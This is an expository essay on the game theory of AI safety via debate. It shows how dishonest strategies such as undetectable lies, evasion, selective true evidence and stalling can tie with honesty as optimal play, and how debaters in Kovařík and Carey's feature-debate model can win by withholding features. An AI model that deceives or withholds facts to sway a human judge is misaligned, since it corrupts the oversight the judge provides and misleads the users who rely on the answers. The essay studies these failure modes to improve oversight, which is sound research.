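# Tied optimal strategies in zero-sum AI debate: when dishonest play does as well as honest play

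## The debate game, its value, and what it means for a dishonest strategy to tie

AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems on questions they could not check unaided. Two systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. They hypothesized that two systems playing this game perfectly would produce honest information on questions far beyond the judge's own abilities, since each is rewarded for exposing the other's lies. Game theory defines perfect play exactly, and the definition fixes the score that perfect play earns. But several strategies may earn that score, and there is no guarantee that all of them are honest.

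### How a debate runs

Each debater sees the question and states an answer, and the two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning. One debater's win is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum.

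The standard illustration is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped reading there would side with him. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. Alice cannot win by switching to Hawaii halfway through, because switching concedes that Bali was a good enough objection to Alaska.

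Alice and Bob choose their own positions, unlike lawyers and competitive debaters, who often have to defend one they did not choose. Both may defend the truth. A debater may also answer that the question is too hard. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward that answer only when the debater can defend it against an opponent who claims to know better, because debate is useless if anyone can plead ignorance about anything. An honest strategy means giving the answer and arguments that the debater believes are true, and conceding or admitting ignorance where the evidence calls for it.

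After training, the argument is optional. A user can take the answer and skip the debate.

### Payoffs, value and optimal strategies

A strategy in this game is a complete plan that specifies what to answer and what to say after every possible course of the exchange so far. The payoff is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so a verdict by coin flip is worth 0 on average. Such a game is usually written as a matrix, as for example in von Stengel's *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022). The rows are one player's strategies, the columns are the other's, and each entry is the row player's payoff. The column player's payoff is its negative.

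Take an invented question with one true answer and two false ones. The judge always sees through one of the falsehoods (the crude lie) once the opponent has replied to it. The other (the subtle lie) is beyond the judge, who cannot separate it from the truth whatever the opponent argues, and who therefore flips a coin between them. The row player's expected payoffs are:

| | Opponent is honest | Opponent tells the subtle lie | Opponent tells the crude lie |
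|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| **Subtle lie** | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| **Crude lie** | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Players may also choose between plans at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. A debater who is honest half the time and tells the crude lie the other half earns ½ × 0 + ½ × (−1) = −½ on average against an honest opponent. A best response is a strategy that earns as much as possible against a given opponent, and a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other.

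An honest debater in this game never averages less than 0. No strategy can guarantee more than 0, because the opponent can also be honest. The value of the game, which is the expected payoff each side can guarantee under optimal play, is therefore 0 for both sides. In general, the two sides' values have opposite signs. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every matrix game has a value if players may randomise, meaning that the most the row player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which the column player can limit the row player. A strategy is optimal if it earns at least the value against every opposing strategy. *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs* (2023) gives this definition and adds that two strategies are both optimal exactly when they form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

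*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) applies this framework to debate. For any pair of answers, the argument that follows is a zero-sum game with its own value, which debaters who argue optimally can treat as the payoff for giving those answers. Choosing an answer then becomes a matrix game like the one above. If the designer randomises who speaks first and treats the debaters alike, swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the payoff. This symmetry makes the value of the game 0, and with a win-or-lose verdict a payoff of 0 means winning half of one's debates. In the sense that matters most, a dishonest strategy ties with an honest one when it too can secure half the verdicts against any opponent.

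In the table the subtle lie does exactly that. It is as optimal as honesty.

### All equilibria, or only some

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say this is an empirical question that must be settled for each setting. If the claim holds, they hope that in all Nash equilibria of the game both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, each looking for details and counterarguments that the other missed.

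The table has four equilibria in which neither player randomises. Both debaters are honest in one, both tell the subtle lie in another, and a liar faces an honest opponent in the remaining two. The 2018 hope was that all equilibria would be honest, so it is false of this game even though an honest equilibrium exists. Payoffs can't be used to tell the honest equilibrium from the others, because each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a zero-sum game.

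The 2018 paper is inconsistent about whether honesty needs to be the only optimal strategy or just one of them. In discussing experiments, it expresses the belief that the "best equilibrium" is two honest agents. "Best" presumably means best for the people who will rely on the answers, since the debaters earn the same in every equilibrium. The paper also argues that if an honest agent wins against any liar, honesty is the optimal strategy and an agent trained to optimal play would become honest. This follows if some honest strategy wins more than half the time against every lying strategy, because each lying strategy then falls below the value of the game against at least one opponent and so is not optimal. If the honest strategy only breaks even against some liars, honesty is still optimal, but lying strategies may be optimal too.

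Later theorists have stated the goal in its strong form. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting only if every equilibrium leads to a true answer, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol (the rules of a particular debate game) as successful if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. It is also common to prove only that a good strategy exists. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) states in game terms that the debater with the correct answer has a strategy that secures a given payoff whatever the opponent does. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove that the debater on the correct side of their protocol wins, always or with overwhelming probability, by following the rules honestly, so they call honesty a dominant strategy. No strategy can beat one that always wins,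 but a theorem that a good strategy exists does not rule out another strategy that does equally well.

### Earning the value against one opponent and against all of them

"This lie earns as much as honesty" could mean that the lie does as well against an optimal opponent, or that lying is itself an optimal strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the value is 0 and the optimal strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Against an opponent who does so, a player who always plays rock wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and draws the rest. This averages 0, the value of the game, and no strategy earns more against this opponent. But always playing rock is not optimal, because an opponent who switches to paper wins a point every round. Researchers who build game-playing programs measure this weakness as exploitability, which *Student of Games* (2021) defines as how much a player loses on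 average against a best response, relative to equilibrium play. Always playing rock has an exploitability of one point a round, compared with zero for the optimal strategy.

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) makes the same point with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner of any round involving scissors gets two points. The optimal mixture becomes 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, and every strategy scores 0 on average against an opponent who always uses that mixture. A player therefore couldn't work out the optimal mixture from those scores alone.

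A debate can have this structure if the debaters speak simultaneously, a variant that Irving and colleagues consider. For example, an honest debater might have room for only one rebuttal while its opponent could tell any of several lies. The honest debater may then have to vary which lie it rebuts. A liar who always tells the same lie could do as well against this debater as an honest opponent would, although an opponent who expected that lie would refute it every time.

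The two cases also differ when the opponent adapts. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) gives the example of an opponent who has played rock a thousand times in a row, against whom it seems sensible to play more paper. Similarly, when one debater becomes predictable during training, the other learns the reply. A lie that ties only against one particular opponent is therefore vulnerable to any opponent that adapts. But if a lie guarantees the value, like the subtle lie in the table, no opponent can push it below what honesty guarantees. A strategy that guarantees the value earns exactly the value against every optimal opponent, but a strategy that earns it against one optimal opponent may guarantee much less.

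### What a dishonest debater is dishonest about

So far "lie" has meant a false answer. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's plain-language account of the proposal, contains examples that call for finer distinctions. In one game, two people debate whether a photograph that the judge cannot see shows a cat or a dog. Alice truthfully says cat and points to a small rectangle whose centre is the cat's green eye. Bob has given a false answer, dog, and now supports it with a false statement, that the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of it. Each debater may also reveal one pixel of the photograph, and the debaters cannot fake these pixels.

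True statements can still mislead. In a companion game, the judge is a program that must identify a handwritten digit from a few revealed pixels. In OpenAI's illustration, the digit is a 5. Alice claims it is a 6 and reveals pixels along the bottom curve, where a 5 and a 6 look alike. Bob answers with pixels from the top right corner, where most sixes have none. Everything Alice reveals is true, but she is dishonest in what she selects, and a debater with a correct answer could select evidence the same way. An evasive debater also misleads without saying anything false, by hedging, stalling, or withholding the fact that would settle the matter.

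A tie can occur at any of these levels without occurring at the others, so it matters which levels a given result covers. Kovařík and Carey measure a debate's error by how far the winning answer is from the truth. In the model they solve, debaters can only report true facts about the world, on the grounds that a lie would be a bad move anyway if the opponent can point it out and the judge can test and punish it. That is reasonable for such lies, but it means their definition of truth promotion excludes only false answers. Two debaters could both give the right answer, one candidly and the other through a slanted selection of facts, and the debate would count as truth-promoting. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, observe more generally that a correct verdict does not determine which true claims a debater presents or how the debater frames and orders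 them, and that many strategies can win.

The 2018 hope is about honesty, or whether agents try to tell the truth, while the formal definitions are about correctness, or whether the answer is true. The two coincide for debaters who know the answer, as Kovařík and Carey assume theirs do, but a mistaken debater can be honest and still give a wrong answer.

### Why a tie matters for training

The value of the game in the table is 0, and honesty guarantees that value, but proving both facts would not show that training produces honest systems. When two systems are trained on this game, the subtle lie earns the same reward as honesty against every possible opponent, so the reward does not favor either strategy. Which one the systems learn depends on something outside the game, perhaps the model that training started from or chance. If they learn the subtle lie, a user who later skips the debate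 reads a false answer with no rebuttal, though a rebuttal would not have helped the judge anyway.

A dishonest strategy might survive training even without an exact tie. Irving and colleagues concede that no practical system will reach optimal play and that what matters is how agents behave near it, so a lie that loses to honesty by a very small margin might persist. They also describe how training could cycle: both agents learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies because they no longer meet any, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. This could happen even if honesty were the only optimal strategy, and OpenAI acknowledged at the time that it had no guarantee of reaching optimal play or correct statements.

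The evidence on ties comes in several kinds. Theorems about matrix games are exact but take the payoffs as given. Solved models of debate supply payoffs, but only for worlds much simpler than a real dispute. Informal arguments get closer to real disputes but are less rigorous. For example, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* argues that a judge could not tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one if a liar can keep arguing forever. Proofs about protocols establish what honest play can guarantee under stated conditions, while learning theory addresses which of several equally rewarded strategies a training algorithm will reach. Experiments show what trained systems did with a particular judge. In *When Debate Fails*, debaters settled into degenerate or uninformative play even though the researchers had matched the rewards to the theory. Win-loss records alone can rarely establish that a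 tie would hold against every opponent.

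## What the theory of matrix games proves about tied strategies

Theorems about matrix games determine exactly which strategies are optimal for any given payoffs, but they cannot show how a real judge would score an evasive debater. A game with three strategies can illustrate most of these theorems.

Suppose each debater must choose between being honest, being evasive and lying. An evasive debater breaks even with an honest opponent, because the judge hears no false claim from either side and has no basis for preferring one. An honest debater usually exposes a liar and wins 80% of their debates. An evasive debater holds back the facts that would expose the liar, and wins only 40%. These numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an 80–20 record is worth 0.6 per debate and a 40–60 record is worth −0.2. The row player's expected payoffs are:

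| | Opponent is honest | Opponent is evasive | Opponent lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| **Evasive** | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| **Lie** | −0.6 | +0.2 | 0 |

The game is symmetric between the two debaters, so its value is again 0. Raghavan proves in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* that both players in such a game have the same optimal strategies. A strategy is therefore optimal for either debater if its average payoff is at least 0 against each of the three columns.

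Let *h*, *e* and *l* be the probabilities that a debater is honest, evades and lies. Its average payoff is −0.6*l* against an honest opponent, 0.2*l* against an evasive one and 0.6*h* − 0.2*e* against a liar. The first payoff is negative unless *l* = 0, so an optimal debater never lies. The third is negative unless *e* ≤ 3*h*. Since *h* + *e* = 1 when *l* = 0, *e* can be at most ¾. The optimal strategies are therefore all the mixtures with no lies and at most 75% evasion.

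The limit on evasion is the point beyond which lying has a positive expected payoff. Against an opponent who evades 75% of the time and is otherwise honest, a liar's expected payoff is ¼ × (−0.6) + ¾ × 0.2 = 0, so the limit is 75%. In general, if honesty beats lying by a margin *a* and evasion loses to lying by a margin *b*, the limit is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If honest debaters improved until they beat liars every time, *a* would rise to 1 and the limit to 83%. Better refutation of lies therefore allows more evasion, because less honesty is needed to deter lying.

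### Two optimal strategies imply infinitely many

The optimal strategies in this game form a line segment from complete honesty to a mixture of 25% honesty and 75% evasion. In any matrix game, every mixture of two optimal strategies is also optimal. If two strategies each average at least the value of the game against every opponent, then a player who flips a coin to choose between them does too, however biased the coin. A zero-sum game therefore has either one equilibrium or infinitely many, as Brandl (2016) points out in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*.

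A strategy is optimal if it satisfies a finite list of linear inequalities: no probability is negative, the probabilities add up to 1, and the payoff against each opposing strategy is at least the value of the game. The solutions form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents or holes, such as a point, a segment, a polygon or a higher-dimensional counterpart. The polytope has finitely many corners, and every optimal strategy is a weighted average of them. Raghavan describes Shapley and Snow's (1950) method for finding the corners by solving small systems of equations taken from the payoff matrix.

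In debate, optimal strategies can therefore differ in how often they are dishonest. A debater who is candid in 40% of debates and evasive in the rest plays the three-strategy game as well as one who is always candid. In the earlier game with a subtle lie that the judge could not detect, the segment of optimal strategies runs from always being honest to always telling the lie.

### Which strategies can appear in an optimal mixture

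Evasion loses to lying, so it is not optimal by itself, but it appears in some optimal mixtures, whereas lying appears in none. In general, a pure strategy, meaning one that does not randomise between plans, appears in some optimal mixture exactly when it earns the value of the game against every optimal strategy of the opponent.

Evasion passes this test because it earns 0 against every opponent who never lies. A liar earns −0.6 + 0.8*e* against an opponent who evades with probability *e* and is otherwise honest. This equals 0 when *e* is 75%, so lying ties with honesty against one optimal opponent. But lying earns −0.6 against an opponent who is always honest, and one such result is enough to fail the test.

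Shapley, Karlin and Bohnenblust (1949) proved the criterion in *Solutions of Discrete, Two-Person Games*, a RAND paper that appeared in print the following year. One direction is easy to prove. Against an optimal opponent, no strategy earns more than the value. If a mixture averages the value against that opponent, each strategy in it must earn exactly the value, because none can earn more to make up for another that earns less.

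For the other direction, they take all the pure strategies that earn the value against every optimal opponent and require the player to choose among them at random a small fraction of the time. They prove that if this fraction is small enough, the player can play the rest of the time so that it still guarantees the value. The resulting mixture is optimal and contains all of those strategies. In the three-strategy game, a debater forced to evade 5% of the time can be honest otherwise and still guarantee 0. If it had to lie 5% of the time, it would lose 0.03 per debate to an honest opponent and could not make up the loss, because no strategy earns more than 0 against honesty.

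Another form of the same result, strict complementarity, says that both players can choose optimal strategies such that every pure strategy is either played with positive probability or earns its player strictly less than the value of the game. Two debaters who each evade half the time meet this condition, since each uses both honesty and evasion, and lying would earn −0.2. Von Stengel traces strict complementarity through Tucker's work on linear inequalities and suggests a corollary in Goldman and Tucker's 1956 paper on linear programming as a reference for the version about games.

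Two debaters who are always honest do not form such a pair, because neither uses evasion but neither would lose anything by switching to it. Brandl proves that an equilibrium is never the only one if some unused strategy would do as well as the strategies in use, so this game has other equilibria. Those equilibria need not include the unused strategy. For example, when both debaters evade 75% of the time, lying is unused and would do as well as the strategies in use, but no equilibrium includes lying.

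Shapley and colleagues also proved a formula for the number of dimensions in which an optimal strategy can vary. When the value is 0, the dimension is the number of pure strategies that appear in optimal mixtures, minus 1, minus the rank of the payoff matrix with both players restricted to such strategies. The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others. In rock-paper-scissors, all three strategies appear in the optimal mixture and the matrix has rank 2, so the dimension is 0 and there is only one optimal strategy. The payoffs between honesty and evasion are all 0, so the rank is 0 and the dimension is 1. If ten strategies all appeared in optimal mixtures and all broke even with each other, the optimal set would have nine dimensions.

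These results require a finite number of pure strategies. Shapley and colleagues construct an infinite game in which the second player has only one optimal strategy. Infinitely many of the first player's strategies earn the value of the game against it, but the first player's only optimal strategy uses just one of them. A debate that limits the number and length of statements is finite, so the theorems apply to it.

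### Evasion ties only while nobody lies

A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy never does worse than it and sometimes does better. Honesty weakly dominates evasion in the three-strategy game. The two strategies earn the same against honest and evasive opponents, but honesty earns 0.8 more against a liar, so they tie only if the opponent never lies.

Game theorists have proposed refinements of equilibrium to remove strategies like this. In an undominated equilibrium, neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. In Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium (1975), each player's strategy must remain a best response when the opponent occasionally chooses other strategies by mistake, for at least one pattern of ever rarer mistakes. In two-player games these refinements select the same equilibria. Here, replacing evasion with honesty would improve any mixture that contains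 evasion, so the only equilibrium that survives is for both debaters to always be honest.

This is matrix game theory's most encouraging result for debate, but the penalty for evasion may be tiny. If the opponent lies in one debate out of a thousand, evasion lowers the average payoff by 0.0008 per debate. The refinements depend only on the sign of that difference, whereas a training process has to detect the difference itself. How training moves among tied strategies is a question for learning theory.

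Adding a bad strategy can also overturn this result. Suppose debaters have a fourth option, nitpicking, or attacking the wording of specific claims. It loses to honesty by 0.1, breaks even with lying, and loses to evasion by 0.3, because an evasive debater makes fewer specific claims to attack. Nitpicking earns less than honesty against every opponent, so no optimal debater uses it and the optimal strategies stay the same. But evasion does better than honesty against a nitpicker, so honesty no longer dominates evasion. Every mixture with at most 75% evasion is again undominated and satisfies both refinements. Myerson observed in 1978 that trembling-hand perfection has this weakness in general, since adding a strategy that no sensible player would use can change which equilibria are perfect.

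Myerson's alternative, proper equilibrium, assumes that players make serious mistakes far less often than minor ones. In *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*, Miltersen and Sørensen describe a procedure for finding one, which they credit to Dresher and van Damme. The procedure starts with the optimal strategies and assumes that the opponent errs by using only pure strategies that appear in no optimal mixture. It keeps those optimal strategies that guarantee the highest payoff against these errors, and repeats until no further errors can be exploited.

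In the original game, the only such error is lying. Honesty gains the most from it, 0.6, so the procedure selects honesty. Nitpicking adds a second kind of error, and complete honesty now guarantees only 0.1, its margin against a nitpicker. A debater who evades half the time earns 0.2 against both a liar and a nitpicker, and no other optimal strategy guarantees as much. The procedure selects 50% evasion because it selects whichever optimal strategy best exploits an opponent's errors, whether or not that strategy is honest.

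### Exact duplicates

In the earlier game with a subtle lie, honesty and the subtle lie have identical rows, so they earn the same whatever the opponent does. Neither dominates the other, and occasional mistakes by the opponent don't separate them. Proper equilibrium doesn't separate them either, because it penalises a strategy only when another is a better reply, and neither of these is ever a better reply than the other.

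No refinement based only on payoffs can separate such duplicates, because swapping the labels "honest" and "subtle lie" would leave the matrix unchanged. The tie comes from judge indifference, meaning that the judge is equally likely to favour either strategy regardless of its truthfulness. To remove the tie, the designer must either change the game, for example by giving the judge evidence that distinguishes the two strategies, or use a tie-breaker from outside the game.

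Some duplicates are harmless. A plan for a debate includes instructions for exchanges that can never occur if the debater follows it. A debater who always opens with Alaska may still have instructions for defending Bali, and changing them has no effect on the debate. Whether a duplicate matters depends on what the debater says in debates that do take place.

### Lost positions

Suppose a debater is defending a false answer, by choice or because it had to, and an opponent who argues perfectly is certain to win. The game's value for the losing debater is then −1. Defeat is the worst possible outcome, so every strategy guarantees at least −1. Every strategy is therefore optimal for the losing debater, including conceding, stalling and lying outrageously.

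This situation is common if the judge's verdict is predictable. When debaters take turns, see everything said so far and cannot draw, one of them can always force a win, as can be shown by working backwards from the final statement. So once the two answers and the speaking order are fixed, one debater starts in a lost position.

Miltersen and Sørensen give an example with the same structure, which they call parsimonious penny matching. Bob hides a penny heads up or tails up, and Alice wins it if she guesses correctly. Bob can also tease her by only pretending to hide a penny, and then she wins nothing whatever she guesses. His only optimal strategy is to tease, and the value is 0, the least Alice can receive. Every way of guessing is therefore optimal for her. None is weakly dominated, since guessing heads more often helps if the penny is heads up and hurts if it is tails up, so undominated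 and trembling-hand perfect equilibrium rule out none of them. Proper equilibrium selects an even mixture of heads and tails, which gives her half a penny on average if Bob makes the mistake of hiding one.

The refinements can be harmful when the losing player is a debater who ought to concede. Take another set of invented payoffs, for a debater defending a false answer:

| | Opponent refutes fully | Opponent replies carelessly |
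|---|---|---|
| **Concede** | −1 | −1 |
| **Evade** | −1 | −0.8 |
| **Lie** | −1 | −0.4 |

All three strategies are optimal because a perfect opponent always gives a full refutation. But a careless opponent sometimes lets a lie succeed, while a debater who concedes always loses. Lying therefore weakly dominates both conceding and evading, and every refinement discussed above selects it. The same reasoning favoured honesty over evasion in the three-strategy game, but here it favours lying over an honest concession.

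A designer could break this tie by reducing the penalty for conceding. If a debater who conceded lost 0.5 and the opponent gained 0.5, the game would still be zero-sum, and conceding would be the only optimal strategy in a lost position. The disadvantage is that debaters could then try false answers at less risk, because they could concede and take half the usual loss.

### Are ties too rare to matter?

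Shapley and colleagues proved that among matrices of any given size, those with a unique solution form a dense and open set. The set is dense, so an arbitrarily small change to the payoffs can give any game a unique solution, and open, so sufficiently small further changes keep the solution unique. Brandl cites a related result by Jonasson (2004): if payoffs are drawn independently from a continuous distribution symmetric about 0, the optimal strategies are unique with probability 1. One might conclude that exact ties have little practical importance, since a real judge would never be perfectly neutral between honesty and evasion.

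A slight bias would break the tie in the three-strategy game, but it could do so in either direction. If the judge favours honesty over evasion by any margin, complete honesty becomes the only optimal strategy. If evasion instead beats honesty by a margin of 0.01, winning 50.5% of their debates, the three strategies form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in which evasion beats honesty, honesty beats lying and lying beats evasion. The only optimal strategy is then to be honest 24.7% of the time, evade 74.1% and lie 1.2%. As the bias shrinks to zero, this mixture approaches the 75% evasion end of the original segment.

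The theorem thus replaces a tie with a result that depends on a very small bias. That bias would be hard to measure, since it would take about 40,000 debates between honest and evasive debaters for a win rate of 50.5% to be two standard errors from 50%.

Uniqueness also doesn't favour honesty in general. Brandl studies random games that treat both players alike, under conditions that make the optimal strategy unique with probability 1. In a game with *n* pure strategies, each set containing an odd number of them has probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the set that the optimal strategy uses, and sets with an even number have probability zero. Any particular strategy, including any particular lie, therefore has a 1 in 2 chance of being part of the optimal mixture. With ten strategies, the chance that one specified strategy is optimal by itself is 1 in 512. Debate is not a random game, and its designers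 hope that honesty has an advantage, but any advantage has to come from how people judge arguments.

The more direct answer to the objection is that debates do not produce typical matrices. The theorem allows every entry to vary independently, and Brandl warns that uniqueness in almost all games of a broad class need not carry over to narrower classes. Suppose a first speaker makes one of two opening statements, the second speaker gives one of two replies, and the first speaker closes with one of two remarks. There are only eight possible transcripts, so the judge gives only eight verdicts. But a complete plan for the first speaker specifies an opening and a closing remark for each of the four possible exchanges, which makes 32 plans. The second speaker has four plans. The matrix therefore has 128 entries, with each verdict appearing 16 times, and every plan of the first speaker has three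 exact duplicates. A small change to a verdict changes all 16 of its entries together, so the duplicate plans remain duplicates.

Win-or-lose verdicts also create equal payoffs, but some games with such verdicts always have a unique solution. Brandl cites a theorem by Fisher and Ryan (1992) that proves this for symmetric games in which one of any two different strategies always beats the other. Debates rarely meet this condition. For instance, if a judge always favours whoever speaks last and the designer randomises the speaking order, two different strategies each win half their debates against each other. Duplicate strategies also break even. Even when the condition holds, the unique solution may be worse than a tie between honest and dishonest strategies. If evasion always beat honesty, honesty always beat lying and lying always beat evasion, the only optimal strategy would be to be honest,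 lie and evade a third of the time each.

Optimal strategies that are not duplicates can tie even when every transcript has a different payoff. Suppose the first speaker opens with argument A or argument B, and the second speaker gives a strong or a weak reply. After A, the first speaker earns 0 if the reply is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. After B, it earns −0.5 if the reply is strong and −0.2 if it is weak. The value of the game is 0, so an optimal second speaker must give the strong reply to A. Either reply to B is optimal, because even the weak one leaves the first speaker with less than the 0 it could get by opening with A. Both replies to B remain optimal if the four payoffs change slightly. An optimal debater may therefore answer a poor argument with a dishonest reply, provided the reply keeps the opponent from earning more than the value of the game.

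This kind of tie disappears when we work backwards from the end of the debate and choose the best reply in every position. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007) show that a simple procedure of this type finds a proper equilibrium whenever players see all earlier moves. However, the best reply is the one the judge favors most, which may be the dishonest one.

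## Solved models of debate: questions the judge cannot settle

The payoffs in the tables so far were invented. Deriving payoffs from a debate requires a description of what the debaters can say and how the judge reacts. Kovařík and Carey solve a simple model that specifies both, which they call feature debate. On some questions in the model, a range of answers ties, and the true answer can fall outside that range and lose.

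### Feature debate

A world in this model is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The features could be the pixels of a photograph. The true answer to a question is the value of some function of the features, which is also between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, yes is 1 and no is 0, and the judge can read an answer in between as a probability. The error of an answer is its distance from the true answer.

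Both debaters know every feature. They choose their answers at the same time, and chance decides who speaks first. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time, without repeating any, until each has revealed *N*. The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how common different worlds are and updates on the 2*N* revealed features by Bayes' rule. The judge's final belief is the average value of the function over all worlds that have those features, weighted by each world's probability.

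If the judge's final belief is *b* and the debaters answered *a*₁ and *a*₂, the first debater earns |*b* − *a*₂| − |*b* − *a*₁| and the second earns the negative of that. Each debater therefore wants the judge's final belief to be close to its own answer and far from its opponent's. The truth affects the payoff only through the features that debaters can reveal.

This is enough for honesty to win when the function depends on at most *N* features, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. The judge then ends up believing the truth, and the true answer is the only optimal one. With *N* + 1 relevant features, this is no longer guaranteed, and the error can be as large as 1.

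### Why a whole interval of answers ties

The debater with the higher answer wants to raise the judge's belief, and the other wants to lower it. The second speaker has an advantage because it sees each of the opponent's choices before making its own. Suppose both debaters argue optimally. Let *L* be the judge's final belief when the debater trying to lower it speaks second, and *U* the final belief when the debater trying to raise it speaks second. *L* is never greater than *U*. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly those from *L* to *U*.

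The proof needs only the random speaking order. Whatever two different answers the debaters give, the belief ends at *L* half the time and at *U* half the time. An answer between *L* and *U* has distances from the two ends that add up to *U* − *L*, so its average distance from the final belief is half the width of the interval. An answer outside the interval has the same average distance plus its distance from the nearer end. The widths cancel when we subtract one debater's average from the other's. The first debater's expected payoff is therefore the distance from *a*₂ to the interval minus the distance from *a*₁ to the interval. (The published proof gives half this amount, which makes no difference to which answers are optimal.)

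An answer inside the interval earns at least 0 against every other answer, and an answer outside loses to every answer inside. The answers inside are exact duplicates, so no equilibrium refinement can be used to select among them as long as both debaters then argue optimally.

### An example in which the truth loses

Suppose the question is whether exactly one of two binary features equals 1 (their exclusive-or). The judge thinks each feature independently has a 0.1 probability of being 1. In fact both are 1, so the true answer is 0. Each debater reveals one feature, and a debater who wants to reveal nothing useful can choose from many irrelevant ones.

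The judge starts with a belief of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Seeing that one relevant feature is 1 raises this to 0.9, because the judge expects the other to be 0. Seeing that both are 1 lowers it to 0.

In the first case, the debater pushing the belief up speaks first. If it reveals a relevant feature, its opponent reveals the other relevant feature and the belief falls to 0, so it does better to reveal an irrelevant one. The opponent then does the same, because revealing a relevant feature would raise the belief. The belief stays at 0.18, so *L* = 0.18.

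If the debater pushing up speaks second, it reveals a relevant feature when the opponent has revealed an irrelevant one, and vice versa. The judge ends at 0.9 in both cases, so *U* = 0.9.

Every answer from 0.18 to 0.9 is therefore optimal, but the true answer, 0, is not. A debater who answers 0 loses 0.18 on average to any answer in the interval. Against an opponent who answers 0.9, for example, it earns 0.54 if it speaks second and loses 0.9 if it speaks first. If the rules allowed only yes or no, the false answer would beat the true one by 0.08, because 1 is closer to the interval than 0 is. The debater who answers 0.9 wins by leaving out a feature, and neither debater makes a false statement about any feature.

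The truth can also fall inside the interval. Suppose four features have the same probabilities and all equal 1, and the question is the average of two numbers: the exclusive-or of the first two features, and 1 minus the exclusive-or of the last two. The true answer is 0.5 and the optimal answers run from 0.41 to 0.59, so the truth ties with every false answer in that range.

In the two-feature example, the wide tie occurs only when both features equal 1, which the judge expects in just one world out of a hundred. Each of the other 99 worlds has a single optimal answer, which is off by only 0.1. That answer is 0.9 if exactly one feature is 1, and 0.1 if neither is. A judge who reasons well should expect to be misled in rare worlds. But Kovařík and Carey warn that such failures could become the norm if the judge is biased. If each feature were 1 in 90% of worlds while the judge still assumed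 10%, the wide tie would occur in 81% of worlds.

### A unique optimal answer can also be false

Suppose instead that the judge thinks each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Seeing one relevant feature now doesn't change the judge's belief, because the other is as likely to reverse the answer as to leave it unchanged. The belief stays at ½ unless the judge sees both, and either debater can prevent that by revealing an irrelevant feature. The interval shrinks to a single point, and ½ is the only optimal answer.

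There is no tie, but the debate is useless. A user who reads ½ as a probability learns nothing new, though the answer does not mislead them. The debaters know the truth and score higher by withholding it, which is evasion by the standard of honesty used here. If the designer allows only yes or no to prevent evasion, the result is worse, because the true and false answers are both ½ away from the judge's belief and so tie as optimal answers.

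Kovařík and Carey also identify a class of questions that never produce ties. Suppose the judge wants to know how likely some hidden fact is, and the features are independent of one another given whether the fact holds. Each revealed feature then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor, regardless of what came before. Each debater does best by revealing the strongest evidence for their own side, whether they speak first or second, so *L* equals *U* and there is only one optimal answer.

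But that answer counts only the evidence that fits into the debate. Suppose a judge gives a used car an even chance of being reliable. One piece of evidence against the car divides the odds by nine, and six pieces in its favour each double them. All the evidence together gives odds of 64 to 9, or a probability of 88%. If each debater can make only one argument, the odds are 2 to 9 and the unique optimal answer is 18%. It first exceeds 50% with four arguments each and reaches 88% with six. A short debate therefore favours a side with one strong argument over a side with many weak ones.

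So an answer can be the only optimal one and still be dishonest. Ties can also be harmless, because the tied answers may all be close to the truth. Kovařík and Carey prove that this holds when the importance of features declines quickly. In their version, each feature matters at most half as much as the one before, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. A debater can then narrow down the truth by revealing the most important digits, whatever its opponent does.

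### Unfair, unstable and stalling questions

Kovařík and Carey construct three types of question on which debate does especially badly. Only some of them produce ties.

A question is unfair if one side needs more arguments than the other. Suppose the question is whether ten features all equal 1. They do, but the judge starts out considering 0 and 1 equally likely for each. A debater defending the true answer has to reveal all ten features to prove it. Its opponent only has to talk about something else. If each debater can make five arguments, the judge sees five of the ten features and assigns a probability of 1 in 32 to the rest also being 1. The only optimal answer is therefore about 0.03, although the true answer is 1.

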